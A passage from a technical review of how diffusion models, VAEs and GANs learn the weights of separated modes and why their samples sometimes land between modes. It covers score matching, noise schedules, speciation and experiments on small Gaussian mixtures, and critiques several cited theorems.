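One crude repair is to cluster the data, fit each cluster separately and weight the fits by cluster size, as *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* suggests. Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gaps between modes. They mix the data with draws from a broad Gaussian that covers all the modes, fit a model to the mixture by score matching, and then subtract the Gaussian. On four isolated Gaussians in the plane with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the KL divergence from the data to the fitted model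 was 0.17 with this method, compared with 3.52 for ordinary score matching.

### What many noise levels add

Diffusion training also fills the gap, by blurring the modes into each other at many noise levels. Song and Ermon's test on two Gaussians showed that this is enough to recover the weights when the scores are exact. The reason is an old identity between scores and likelihood. If p and q both undergo the same variance-preserving noise, the KL divergence between them falls at a rate of ½β_t times their Fisher divergence at that moment. Adding up the losses gives

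KL(p ‖ q) = ½ ∫ β_t · F_t dt + KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

where F_t is the Fisher divergence between the noisy versions and T is the final noise level.

The KL divergence between ν and its 80:20 copy is 0.22. About three quarters of this comes from noise levels at which the centres lie between ±0.5 and ±2. Under a common linear schedule, with ᾱ_t = exp(−10t²) for t from 0 to 1, those levels take up about a fifth of the time. The first 43% of the schedule, where the centres are still beyond ±4, contributes only about one part in ten thousand of the divergence, so a model could get the score right at all of those early levels and still have the wrong weights.

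*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) uses the identity to prove a theorem about estimation. Each response follows one of two regression lines with opposite slopes, and both the slopes and the weights are unknown. The estimates minimise the score matching loss integrated over noise levels. With enough data, they have the same covariance as maximum likelihood estimates, provided that the signal left at the final noise level tends to zero as the dataset grows. Integrating over noise levels therefore removes the very large loss of efficiency that plain score matching suffers.

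This is a stronger result about weights than earlier work had provided. Luo and Hashemi describe Qin and Risteski's 2024 proof, often cited as the first formal proof that annealing helps statistically, as covering only the centres of a Gaussian mixture whose weights and covariance are known. For known centres and an unknown weight, they point to a 2026 paper by Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues, who obtained an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. All of these results concern small parametric models and estimators that reach the minimum of the loss, and a large network trained for a limited time meets neither condition.

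### Taking the weights from the data instead

A sampler can also reproduce the right weights without learning them. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, use only the score of the clean data, but they start each Langevin chain at a randomly chosen training example and stop it early. If 30% of the examples lie in the left-hand mode, about 30% of the chains start there. Each chain runs long enough to produce a new sample from its own mode and stops before it is likely to cross to the other. For ν at m = 10, a crossing takes on the order of e⁵⁰ units of time, so a chain has plenty of time to produce a sample first.

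Koehler and Vuong's theorem covers mixtures of K components whose log-densities are smooth and strongly concave. If the learned score is accurate on average over the data, the theorem guarantees samples within any chosen total variation distance of the data distribution, even though the score may be badly wrong in the gaps between components. The required number of starting points does not depend on the dimension, and for fixed K the running time grows polynomially with the dimension. The dependence on K is much worse, though they suspect it could be improved.

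Stopping early is essential because a chain run to equilibrium would end up with the weights implied by the learned score, which score matching failed to learn correctly. The starting points matter too. Koehler and Vuong warn against starting from the centre of each component, and their counterexample is an equal mixture of two high-dimensional Gaussians, both centred at the origin, with variances 1 and 2. The narrower Gaussian has a far higher density near the origin, so chains that start there settle into it and miss the other half of the data.

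One argument for avoiding noisy scores is that they can be hard to compute. For certain simple distributions over matrices, the clean score is easy to compute, but computing the score at intermediate noise is as hard as the planted clique problem, which most researchers believe has no efficient algorithm. However, the method needs a store of real examples each time it generates, and its weights can be no more accurate than the proportions in that store.

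### The diffusion score sensitivity index

Dennehy and colleagues ask how accurate a diffusion model's weights must be if its loss is small. They consider a family of mixtures with fixed components and a variable weight. For a true weight w*, they define the diffusion score sensitivity index as

L(w*) = inf over w of ℓ(w, w*) / (w − w*)²

where ℓ(w, w*) is the squared difference between the scores of the two mixtures, averaged over the noisy data and over all noise levels, with each level weighted by 1 − ᾱ_t. It follows directly that

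(w − w*)² ≤ ℓ(w, w*) / L(w*)

A small loss guarantees nearly correct weights when the index is large, but when the index is close to zero, a model can have a very small loss and badly wrong weights.

For two unit-variance Gaussians with centres 9 apart, Dennehy and colleagues report an index of at least 0.37 for every true weight, so the squared weight error is at most about 2.7 times the loss. A figure caption in the same paper gives 0.27, which would raise the factor to 3.7. The 0.37 in the text is more plausible, because integrating the score difference directly for equal weights gives 0.37 with an unweighted loss and roughly a third with their weighting.

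Still, the bound guarantees a mode weight to within one percentage point only if the loss is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The loss is a sum over all coordinates, so for a 784-pixel image this means an average squared error below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. Most of a real network's error is unrelated to the mode weights, but the bound has to allow for all of it affecting them. The loss here is the excess over the best possible network's loss, because the noise-prediction loss used in training never falls to zero.

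#### The theorem for two Gaussians

The main theorem gives a lower limit on the index that holds in any dimension. It assumes two Gaussian components with identity covariance, a linear noise schedule β_t = β₁t, and candidate weights between a and 1 − a. Under these assumptions, the index exceeds

(1 − Φ(D√ᾱ₁)) · (√(k² + 16) − k) / (7β₁ w*(1 − w*)) · exp(−(k² + k)/4)

where D is the distance between the centres, ᾱ₁ is the signal left at the final noise level, and k = log((1 − a)/a) + |log((1 − w*)/w*)|. The proof uses the unweighted loss. It follows points from each component through the deterministic version of the noising process, finds the stretch of noise levels in which r is neither 0 nor 1, and adds up the score difference over that stretch. The dimension drops out because changing the weight alters the score only along the line through the two centres, and a Gaussian looks the same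 along that line in ten dimensions as in ten thousand.

The guaranteed value is much lower than the computed one. With D = 9, β₁ = 20 and equal weights, the formula gives 0.017 if candidate weights stay between 0.2 and 0.8, and about 0.00003 if they can go as low as 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that the index cannot vanish, but the computed value gives a better estimate of its size.

Dimension also matters through D, the distance between modes. If every coordinate contributes to the difference between two modes, D grows like the square root of the dimension, and the factor 1 − Φ(D√ᾱ₁) shrinks unless the schedule ends with less signal. With β₁ = 20, the factor is 0.48 at D = 9 and about 0.0004 at D = 500. The farther apart the modes start, the more noise the schedule must add to merge them.

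The inequality is also limited to learned scores that match some mixture with the correct components and a possibly wrong weight. Dennehy and colleagues reasonably argue that any network close enough to the true score at all noise levels will also generate accurate weights, but a network's errors need not look like a misplaced switching point.

#### How can noise reveal more about the weights?

Adding noise to data cannot create information. By the data-processing inequality, adding the same noise to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. It seems to follow that if the weight cannot be determined from clean data, it cannot be determined from noisy data either.

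Counting clean data points reveals the weight, but the clean score hides it. Dennehy and colleagues answer the objection by treating a score field, observed with some random error, as a kind of data. They prove that no procedure that doesn't depend on the weight can turn an observation of the clean score into one of the noisy score, so the inequality does not order the two. The identity between KL divergence and Fisher divergence leads to the same conclusion more directly. The information about the weight falls as noise increases, and the Fisher divergence at each noise level measures how fast it is falling. For ν, it barely falls until the bells meet, so the scores before then are uninformative. Almost all of the 0.22 is lost between that point and the point where the bells have merged, so the scores at those noise levels are the informative ones.

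Dennehy and colleagues also compare two groups of estimators of the weight, without assuming that the components are Gaussian. One group uses only the clean score with random error, and the other uses the score at a noise level where the modes overlap. The proof shows that if the score at that noise level responds strongly enough to the weight and the clean score weakly enough, every estimator in the first group has a worst-case squared error at least twice that of the best estimator in the second. The result explains the mechanism but is hard to apply because, as the researchers acknowledge, its conditions cannot be checked by computation.

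#### The schedule can hide the weights again

Because the index averages over time, it depends on how long the schedule spends at the noise levels where the modes overlap. A schedule that passes through these levels in a tenth of the time has an index about ten times smaller, even though the score at each level is just as informative.

Dennehy and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians in ten dimensions, one with a true weight of 0.6. They used the exact score and 100 sampling steps, and changed only the schedule, speeding it up inside the sensitive window. As the index fell, the mode weights in the generated samples became more biased and more variable, while the means and covariances of the modes stayed accurate. They saw the same pattern with a trained model on handwritten digits.

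The bound does not explain the errors in this experiment, because with an exact score the loss is zero and the bound allows no weight error. The errors came from taking too few steps through the window, and the index was a good proxy for the number of steps that landed there. Fast samplers take few steps by design, so they are the obvious place to look for samples that look good but have the wrong weights.

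### When a sample commits to a mode

In high dimensions the sensitive window becomes a sharp event. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, studied two equally weighted Gaussians whose centres move apart like the square root of the dimension d. They measured noise by a time t for which ᾱ_t = e^(−2t), and ran the stochastic sampler backwards from pure noise to time t. There they made two copies of the sample and continued each with its own fresh noise. Copies made early in generation ended in the same mode half of the time, as often as two coin tosses agree. Copies made late always did. The change happens around the speciation time,

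t_S = ½ log d

and takes about one unit of t, however large d is.

For other data, Biroli and colleagues define the speciation time t_S by Λe^(−2t_S) = 1, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. For ν at m = 10 the variance is 101, so speciation falls at ᾱ_t ≈ 0.01, where the two bells merge. They explain this with a potential, an energy landscape for the sample's position along the line between the centres. At high noise the landscape has no barrier between the two sides. A barrier appears around t_S and soon grows too high for the fresh noise to carry a sample across.

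The sampler must therefore determine the weights in a narrow window at very high noise. At d = 1,000,000 the window is centred on ᾱ_t = 10⁻⁶, where the data have shrunk to a thousandth of their original size. *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions* (Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens if the sampler skips this window. It uses two Gaussians with weights p and 1 − p, the exact velocity field and the deterministic sampler, and divides the path from noise to data into equal steps.

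With variance-preserving noise, almost all of the samples end up in the heavier mode because of the first step. If position along the line between the centres is scaled so that the centres are at +1 and −1, pure noise starts close to zero, with a spread of 1/√d. A first step of size ε moves every sample towards the heavier mode by ε(2p − 1). With p = 0.8, 100 steps and d = 1,000,000, this push is 0.006 and the spread is 0.001, so only about one sample in a billion is still on the lighter side, when 20% should end up there. By the next step, the pull towards the nearer mode is stronger than the push, and the samples cannot return. Smaller steps would have let the push act while it was still comparable to the spread. If the weights are equal, there is no push and the samples divide evenly, so a test on balanced data would miss this fault.

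The variance-exploding schedule has the opposite fault. It leaves the data at their original size and adds noise until the noise is about as large as the distance between the modes. Many of the equal steps fall in the window where samples settle into one mode or another, so the weights come out right. But the noise is comparable to the width of a single mode only in the last small part of the path, which the steps skip. In the limit of large d, the samples shrink onto the mode centres and lose the variation within each mode.

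Both schedules work if the steps are spaced unevenly. For variance-preserving noise, Aranguri and colleagues place half of the steps in the first κ/√d of the path, where d is the dimension and κ is a constant. The weights then approach their true values as κ grows, and the number of steps needed does not increase with d, whereas with equal steps it increases like √d. For variance-exploding noise, they place the extra steps at the other end. They tested this version with d = 1,000,000, κ = 3 and 100 steps, and each sample settled into its mode during the first half.

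These theorems show that a perfectly trained model can produce extremely unbalanced samples from mildly unbalanced data if its steps are badly placed. They do not imply that existing image models lose their rarer modes. The DDPM schedule already slows down near the start of generation, much as the corrected schedule does, and the proofs leave out errors in the score and the fresh noise that stochastic samplers add.

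### Training at one noise level

The same window governs what a network learns. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (Klinger, Urfin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small network just flexible enough to represent the score of two unequal Gaussians in high dimensions. One of the network's parameters, a bias inside the tanh, encodes the relative weight of the two Gaussians. The analysis follows training at one fixed noise level and assumes unlimited data.

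At first the network learns only the overall spread of the data and models them as a single Gaussian. The modes appear much later, after a training time proportional to d. If the noise level is low, the network learns the direction in which the modes lie, but the bias stays at its initial value, so the weight it implies depends on the initialisation. If the noise level is near speciation, the network learns both the direction and the weight.

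A real diffusion model trains on all noise levels, and its loss weights each one. Klinger and colleagues conclude that how fast the model learns the mode weights depends on how much of the loss weighting falls near speciation. With unlimited training the loss weighting would not matter, because the exact score minimises the loss at every noise level. In practice training is finite, so a loss weighting chosen for sharp images could leave the mode weights only partly learned.

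Luo and Hashemi also find that, at any noise level fixed in advance, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in their regression problem tends to zero as the two components move apart. This does not conflict with their proof that the integrated loss is as good as maximum likelihood, because every separation has some noise level that reveals the weights, though no single level works for all separations. In the running example, the score at ᾱ_t = 0.01 reveals the weights clearly when m = 10, but when m = 100 the centres are still at ±10 and the score reveals nothing about the weights. The result is therefore a concern for schedules that stop too early, but is only weak evidence against diffusion training with enough noise.

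*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes a blindness that matters more in practice. It studies models that output an energy, the negative log-density up to a constant, and obtain the score by differentiating it. Users need the energy itself to reweight samples, combine several models, or compute free-energy differences in physics. At low noise, the score loss hardly constrains the relative heights of two separated modes in the energy. Averaging the loss over noise levels does not automatically help, because the loss at each level constrains only the energy at that level, so the low-noise and high-noise energies can imply different mode weights.

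Their remedy adds a classification task. The model has to identify the noise level of a noisy example by comparing the densities its energies assign to the example at several levels. If the right-hand mode has weight 0.5 at one level and 0.8 at the next, the comparison is wrong at points inside the modes, where data are plentiful. The classification loss alone cannot fix the weights, because an error shared by all levels cancels out of every comparison. Only the true densities minimize the classification loss combined with the score loss, which is sensitive to the weights at high noise.

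Ordinary sampling is less affected by this fault. It doesn't use the relative heights of distant modes at low noise, because each path has already settled into one mode by then.

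## Theory of how diffusion samplers end up between modes

A diffusion sampler commits most paths to a mode while the noise level is still high. A few paths are still near the midpoint between two modes when little noise is left, and the score then has to push them strongly to one side. The strength of that push depends on how steep the score is at the midpoint.

### How steep the true score is

Take two equally weighted Gaussians on a line, each with variance v, with centres a distance h on either side of zero. Their score is −x/v + (h/v) · tanh(hx/v), and its slope at the midpoint is

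h²/v² − 1/v

For ν at m = 10, this slope is 99. Aithal and colleagues trained their first models on modes at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each neighbouring pair has h = 0.5 and v = 0.0025, so the slope is 40,000 − 400 = 39,600. Such a pair is ν at m = 10 shrunk by a factor of 20, which multiplies the slope of the score by 20² = 400. The score climbs from −193 to +193 between 0.015 to the left of the midpoint and 0.015 to the right. Inside the modes, its slope is −400.

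Noise quickly makes the score less steep between the modes. Under the usual linear schedule with 1,000 steps, the slope at the midpoint is about 3,500 after 20 steps of noising and reaches zero around step 145, where the two modes merge. The function the network has to fit is also less steep than the score, because the network predicts the noise, which is the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱ_t), and this factor is small when the score is steepest. The steepest slope the network has to fit is about 640, at the fifth or sixth step, which is still about 75 times the slope inside the modes at the same step.

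### Why a network learns a gentler curve

At low noise, almost no training examples lie near the midpoint, so a gentler curve there adds very little to the loss. Most training methods also tend to produce gentle curves.

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, works this out for a training set of just two points, −1 and +1, with noise of variance t added and no shrinking. At small t the best possible score is close to (sgn(x) − x)/t, where sgn(x) is the sign of x, so it jumps at zero. Chen fits it with two-layer networks under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For functions of one variable, this amounts to penalising the total curvature ∫|f″(x)|dx. The fitted curves closely follow the true score near each training point and replace the jump with a straight line:

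s(x) = δ/(1 − δ) · x/t for |x| < 1 − δ, with δ = κ√t

Here κ is the number of standard deviations of noise over which the curve stays accurate on the inner side of each point. Stronger weight decay gives a smaller κ. Chen proves that if the loss may exceed its minimum by some ε below 0.015, and κ is large enough for that ε, this curve stays within the allowance at every small t and has a total curvature within a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the smallest possible. At t = 0.01 and κ = 2, the exact score has a total curvature of 20,000, compared with 250 for the straightened score.

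### How a gentler curve leaves samples in the gap

With the straightened score, Chen solves the deterministic reverse process exactly. A path on the straight stretch at time t ends at

x₀ = x_t / (1 − κ√t)

which lies strictly between −1 and +1. All other paths end on a training point, and no path crosses from one group to the other.

A noisy example lies on the straight stretch if its noise has pushed it inwards by more than κ standard deviations, so the first group, which ends between the points, makes up a share of about Φ(−κ). This is 16% for κ = 1, 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.13% for κ = 3. At κ = 2 the mean squared error of the noise prediction exceeds the minimum by only 0.006, so a model can have a nearly minimal loss and still produce a visible band of interpolated samples.

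Chen's model smooths the score at all small noise levels. To see which levels matter, we can take ν at m = 10 and use the exact score until its midpoint slope reaches a cap, then hold the slope at the cap without changing the rest of the tanh shape. Solving the deterministic process numerically gives roughly these shares of samples between −5 and 5.

| Highest slope the score can reach | Share of samples in the gap |
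|---|---|
| 99 (exact score) | 0.00003% |
| 9 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 4% |

A network that misses only the final spike puts very few samples between the modes. For 1% of the samples to land there, its curve must be too gentle from about ᾱ_t = 0.03 onwards, when the bell curves have only just separated.

### A lower bound on the density between modes

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, try to tie the leaked probability directly to the Lipschitz constant of the score. They assume that the data lie on a finite number of separate, bounded surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them. They also assume that the learned score has Lipschitz constant L within some distance of those surfaces. For a point x at distance δ from the nearest surface, they prove that the model's density satisfies

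p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

where C is the model's lowest density on the data and S is the largest size of the learned score in the region. The proof walks in a straight line from the nearest data point to x. The log-density starts at log C or higher, its initial rate of fall is at most S, and that rate can grow by at most L per unit of distance. Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a score with a small L forces probability into the gap.

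The theorem as stated does not support that conclusion. S already limits how fast the log-density can fall along the whole walk, so the total drop is at most Sδ. The L term is unnecessary, and removing it gives a stronger bound with no Lipschitz constant.

Replacing S with the size of the score at the starting point makes the bound depend meaningfully on L, but the bound is still too weak to explain leakage. Suppose the modes are Gaussians of standard deviation σ and the model is accurate inside them. Its score then has a slope of −1/σ² there, so L is at least 1/σ². When L = 1/σ², the repaired bound at the midpoint exactly equals the density that one mode already contributes there, and larger values of L make the bound smaller. For ν at m = 10, the theorem therefore guarantees a midpoint density of no more than about e⁻⁵⁰ relative to the peaks, which the data distribution already has.

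The theorem rules out an exactly empty gap between modes, but the Gaussian noise in DDPM's reverse steps already does that. The theorem also assumes that the learned score is the gradient of the log-density of the final samples, which need not be true of a trained network. The experiments by Bhosale and colleagues are better evidence. Stronger weight decay and smaller training sets both made the learned score smoother and put more samples between modes.

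### Falling to a line, then moving along it

The second account concerns the path of a sample. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, study a mixture of N Gaussians in d dimensions with equal weights and a common standard deviation σ, and give the sampler the exact score. Dividing the noisy sample by √ᾱ_t undoes the shrinking, so that the mode centres stay put. On a clock u that runs forward as the noise falls, the position y then follows a simple rule:

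dy/du = c(y) − y

where c(y) is the average of the mode centres, each weighted by the probability that y came from it. The sample always heads for its current best guess of the centre.

Suppose that from some time on, two modes i and j are clearly closer to the sample than all the others. The precise condition is that every other mode's squared distance exceeds the nearer one's by at least 2κ times the variance of a noisy mode. (This κ is unrelated to Chen's.) The average c(y) then lies almost on the segment between the two centres, and the sample's distance from the segment satisfies

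distance ≤ constant × (starting distance × e^(−u) + N · e^(−κ))

Once the sample is near the segment, it stays there. For a Gaussian mixture, the factor e^(−u) behaves as expected, shrinking the sideways offset to the normal width of a mode.

What remains is motion along the segment. Let ξ be the position, with 0 at mode i and 1 at mode j, and let r(ξ) be the probability that the sample came from mode j. Then dξ/du = r(ξ) − ξ, up to a small error from the other modes. This motion has three balance points, one near each mode and one at the midpoint. The two near the modes are stable. The one at the midpoint is unstable, like a pencil standing on its tip, and a small displacement from it grows at the rate

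λ = ℓ²/(4σ̃²) − 1

where ℓ is the distance between the centres and σ̃² = σ² + (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t is the variance of a noisy mode after undoing the shrinking. With unequal weights, the unstable point moves towards the lighter mode.

A displaced sample can still run out of time. The trapping proposition fixes a small radius ϑ around the midpoint, measured as a fraction of ℓ, and supposes that an amount τ of rescaled time remains. If the sample starts closer to the midpoint than

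ϑ · exp(−Λτ), with Λ = λ_max + 2(1 + λ_max)²ϑ

then it is still within ϑ of the midpoint at the end. It must also satisfy ϑ < λ_min/(2(1 + λ_max)²), where λ_min and λ_max are the extremes of λ over the remaining time.

The same geometry helps explain why models trained on a square grid of modes rarely interpolate along the diagonals. In any rectangle, the squared distances from a point to two opposite corners have the same sum as the squared distances to the other two. Two diagonal corners therefore cannot both be close to the sample while the other two are clearly farther away. The argument does not cover the centre of a grid square, where all four modes are equally near and the two-mode condition fails.

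### What the fresh noise does

The fresh noise in a stochastic sampler knocks a sample off the unstable point. Ashiq and colleagues state this as a bound on the probability of ending within a distance ϑ of the plane halfway between the modes. Their conditions concern the deterministic part of the motion across that plane, called the drift. Within 2ϑ of the plane, the drift at time t is at most k(t) times the distance from it. Beyond ϑ, the drift points outwards and is at least ρ times the distance. The bound is

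P ≤ (4/π) · exp(−π²H / (16(1 + K)²ϑ²)) + 2 · exp(−ρϑ²/(2η))

where H and K are the totals of β_t/2 and k(t) over the remaining time, and η is the largest value of β_t/2. The first term covers samples that never leave the neighbourhood, and the second covers samples that leave and come back.

This bound is vacuous, because its right-hand side is never below 1.26, whatever the constants, and no probability exceeds 1. At distance ϑ both conditions apply, so k(t) must be at least ρ. With q = ρϑ²/(2η), the first exponent is then at most about 0.077/q in size, and the second is exactly q. No q makes both terms small, because the first is small only for a tiny q and the second only for a large one. A further proposition extends the bound to learned scores and has the same problem.

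The idea is sound, and a calculation shows how much the noise can help. Suppose a sample is at the midpoint when a noisy mode has standard deviation σ̃, and that it immediately starts moving towards one centre, a distance h away. With the exact score, the deterministic process ends at a distance h · (σ/σ̃) from that centre. The stochastic process, whose drift uses the whole score instead of half of it, ends on average at h · (σ/σ̃)².

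In the mixture of Aithal and colleagues, with 20 steps of the linear schedule left, this puts the sample 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of the mode for the deterministic process and 3 for the stochastic one. The first sample is still an outlier, while the second would look like an ordinary sample from the mode.

### The claim about exact scores

With exact scores and exact integration, both processes end at the data distribution, so neither can leave more samples in the gap between modes than the data have there. Ashiq and colleagues argue that the mechanism behind mode interpolation appears even with the exact score, but this cannot be right as a claim about how many samples end in the gap. They acknowledge this in an appendix, where they state that both samplers have an interpolation rate of zero under the exact score.

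The trapping proposition still holds in this setting, but it applies to almost no samples. For ν, it covers the last stretch of the reverse process, from ᾱ_t = 0.5 to 1, only for samples that start very close to the midpoint. Their distance from it must be at most 10⁻¹⁹ times the distance between the modes, for any choice of the radius ϑ.

If a stochastic path near the midpoint is more likely to escape, more stochastic paths must come near it in the first place, because the totals are equal. Under the exact score, the noise carries some samples out of the gap and others into it, and the two flows balance.

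The result also shows that once too many samples are near the midpoint between two modes, the deterministic sampler leaves most of them there, while the stochastic sampler moves many of them to a mode. Ashiq and colleagues confirmed this using the exact score and samples placed by hand on the segment between the modes. In their trained model on 25 modes, 73.5% of the deterministic paths that came near a midpoint late in sampling ended between modes, compared with 10.3% of the stochastic ones.

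Score error is the obvious source of the excess samples between modes, and it can also slow their escape. For a learned score, the growth rate λ at the balance point is the variance of a noisy mode times the slope of the learned score there. In Chen's example at t = 0.01 with κ = 2, the growth rate is 99 for the true score and 0.25 for the smoothed score, and the smoothed score's rate falls to zero as the noise disappears. If the error is large enough to make the learned score slope downwards at the balance point, that point becomes stable and attracts samples. Ashiq and colleagues point out that an error in the other direction would speed up the escape, so the effect of a score error depends on its direction as well as its size.

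The other possible source of samples between modes is the finite number of steps. A plain Euler step multiplies a small displacement by 1 plus its growth, while exact integration would multiply it by the exponential of that growth. For ν at m = 10, N steps can stretch the region around the midpoint by a factor of at most (1 + 50/N)^N. With three steps this factor is about 5,500, so by the bound for generators at least 0.07% of the samples land in the gap. With ten well-placed steps it can reach 60 million, which is enough for a clean gap. The finite number of steps alone therefore matters mainly when the steps are very few or badly placed. Ashiq and colleagues found that their deterministic sampler still interpolated more than the stochastic one as they gave it more steps.

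### The same smoothing as generalisation

The jump that smoothing removes exists between any two training examples. A network with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce all of these jumps, because it would learn the score of the noisy training set, and sampling with that score only returns the training examples. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore attributes generalisation to the ways training falls short of this minimum. It lists smoothing as one of several explanations, alongside network architecture, noise in the training targets and training length.

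Chen's result was meant to explain this useful side. When the training points lie along a line in a high-dimensional space, the score perpendicular to the line is already linear, so smoothing does not change it. Samples still fall onto the line and spread out along it. Stopping the exact process early would leave them scattered around the training points in every direction.

Networks trained without weight decay behave similarly on curved data. With training points evenly spaced on a circle, Chen found that the samples filled the straight chords between neighbouring points, forming a regular polygon. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of a chord is 0.29 inside it with 4 training points, 0.05 with 10 and 0.0005 with 100. The same interpolation therefore produces impossible samples with 4 points and good new ones with 100.

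Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why smoothing a score tends to respect the shape of the data. Averaging the score over a small window is the same as averaging the log-density over it, provided the window does not change much from place to place. The log-density of empty space is close to minus infinity, so any average that includes empty space is very low. Averaging the density itself, as a classical kernel estimate does, instead spreads probability into the empty space. For data on a flat surface, they prove that smoothing the score with any such window has exactly the same effect as smoothing only along the surface, and they prove an approximate version for curved surfaces. They also show that windows of different shapes make the model fill in different surfaces through the same training points.

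By the same reasoning, the gap in ν at m = 10 stays nearly empty. Smoothing the log-density with a Gaussian window of width 1 raises the density at the midpoint from about e⁻⁵⁰ of the peak to about e⁻⁴², whereas smoothing the density itself would raise it to about e⁻²⁵. The gap fills only when the window is about 0.63m wide. Chen's straight line always spans the whole gap, so the share of interpolated samples does not depend on the gap's width. Aithal and colleagues saw less interpolation between modes that were farther apart, which fits a window of fixed width better than Chen's line.

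### Useful novelty and impossible samples

The true data density at a sample distinguishes interpolation within a mode from interpolation between modes. Bhosale and colleagues class an output as hallucinated if the density there is below a tiny threshold, memorised if the density is above the threshold but the output is very close to a training example, and generalised otherwise. A point halfway between two neighbouring examples in the same mode is therefore generalised or memorised, while a point halfway between two modes is hallucinated.

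The network learns only from examples, so it can distinguish a thinly sampled region from an empty one only by the distances between them. This is easy in one dimension. In the mixture used by Aithal and colleagues, neighbouring examples near a mode's centre are less than 0.00001 apart, while the gaps between modes are about 0.6 wide. A smoothing window of any width between these two distances would avoid both memorisation and interpolation.

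In many dimensions, examples from different modes may not be much farther apart than examples from the same mode. Take two modes with variance 1 in each of 784 dimensions and centres 20 apart. Two examples from the same mode are typically 39.6 apart, and two from different modes 44.4. If the modes vary in only 10 of those dimensions, the distances are 4.5 and 20.5. Smoothing can therefore fill in the modes without filling the gaps between them much more easily if the data vary in only a few directions.

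Many image models run diffusion on compressed codes instead of pixels, so the compression helps determine which interpolations are valid. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) starts from the view that diffusion models create new images by interpolating training data. It proposes a measure of how valid interpolated codes are, and argues that a code space that scores well on this measure can reduce the impossible samples caused by mode interpolation.

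## Experiments on one- and two-dimensional mixtures

Small Gaussian mixtures allow strict tests of these theories because their densities, scores and mode weights have exact formulas. A researcher can count the samples that fall where data almost never occur, replace a learned score with the true one, and measure a generator's slope directly. Sampling also takes little compute. Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples in three to four hours on one graphics card.

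A mixture like this can show that a model fails on an easy problem, but not how often it fails on photographs, which may have no empty gaps between their modes. The networks are also simple, usually a few fully connected layers without the structure of an image model.

### Three models on the running example

Salmona and colleagues used networks of nearly equal size for their three models. The VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator had the same design, with a one-dimensional latent input and 33,537 parameters, and the score network had 34,665 parameters. They trained each model on the 50,000 draws from ν for 400 epochs. The score-based model generated samples by annealed Langevin dynamics, with 100 steps at each of ten noise levels, so each sample took 1,000 passes through the network.

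At m = 10, the VAE interpolated between the modes, the GAN lost parts of them, and the score-based model did neither. The GAN failed even though Salmona and colleagues had limited the slope of its discriminator to reduce mode collapse. A different GAN loss gave similar results.

The generator's slope is easy to measure when the latent is a single number. Over ten runs at each separation, the GAN's steepest slope was much larger than the VAE's, which is consistent with the GAN's cleaner gap between modes. As m grew, both slopes quickly fell far below e^(m²/2), the slope an exact fit requires.

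Both networks also placed about as few samples between −m/2 and m/2 as their slopes allow. They had therefore learned to be steepest in the right place, and their shares of samples in this gap differed because one network was steeper than the other.

The score-based model gave the two modes slightly uneven weights, though less so than in higher dimensions. The noise levels may be part of the reason. This model adds noise without shrinking the data, so the two modes of ν merge only when the noise has a standard deviation close to m. Salmona and colleagues followed the design of Song and Ermon, who used noise levels from 1 down to 0.01 for images. Salmona and colleagues give 0.01 as their lowest level but do not state the highest. If it was also 1, the modes never merged at the larger values of m. The weights would then have depended on where the sampling chains started and on where the learned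 score changed sign in the gap between the modes. The training data hardly constrain the score there, so a roughly even split would owe more to the symmetry of the example than to what the model learned.

The other mixtures in this section are also poor tests of whether a model learns the correct mode weights. Nearly all of them give every mode the same weight, and the researchers who used them focused on stray samples.

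### Bigger networks and longer training

Salmona and colleagues tried three ordinary ways to make the generator steeper. They first increased the number of layers from two to six, doubling the width with each added layer, so the network grew from 385 parameters to about 2.8 million. The VAE's slope grew linearly with the number of layers. If it was directly proportional, the largest decoder was three times as steep as the smallest and could cut the gap share to about a third of the smallest decoder's. The GAN became much less stable as it grew.

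Longer training made both generators steeper. The VAE's slope grew roughly with the logarithm of training time. The GAN again became less stable.

They also added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and either add it to the output or place it alongside. Over five runs of each design, neither kind produced steeper generators, though the additive kind made the GAN's results vary a little less from run to run.

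These experiments suggest that extra layers and extra training buy slope slowly. They don't exclude a design built specifically to learn a sharp jump.

### GANs with 4, 9 and 25 modes

Tanielian and colleagues trained GANs with two latent variables on two-dimensional mixtures of 4, 9 and 25 modes. They used a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates how far probability must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. They chose this variant because it drops modes less often, which leaves stray samples as the remaining problem.

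When the latent space is two-dimensional, the generator's slope can be plotted as a map. These maps show one cell with a small slope for each mode, separated by steep bands. On the nine-mode mixture, Tanielian and colleagues discarded the 30% of samples where the generator was steepest, and the precision of the rest was almost perfect. The stray samples were therefore concentrated on the borders between cells, as the isoperimetric argument predicts.

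Precision fell as the modes moved apart and as their number grew. With 25 modes at distance 27, it was close to zero. With nine modes at distance 9, it rose during training but levelled off at around 80%, even after 100,000 steps. Tanielian and colleagues attribute this to the generator's steepness, which grows until it reaches a limit. Salmona and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in growth.

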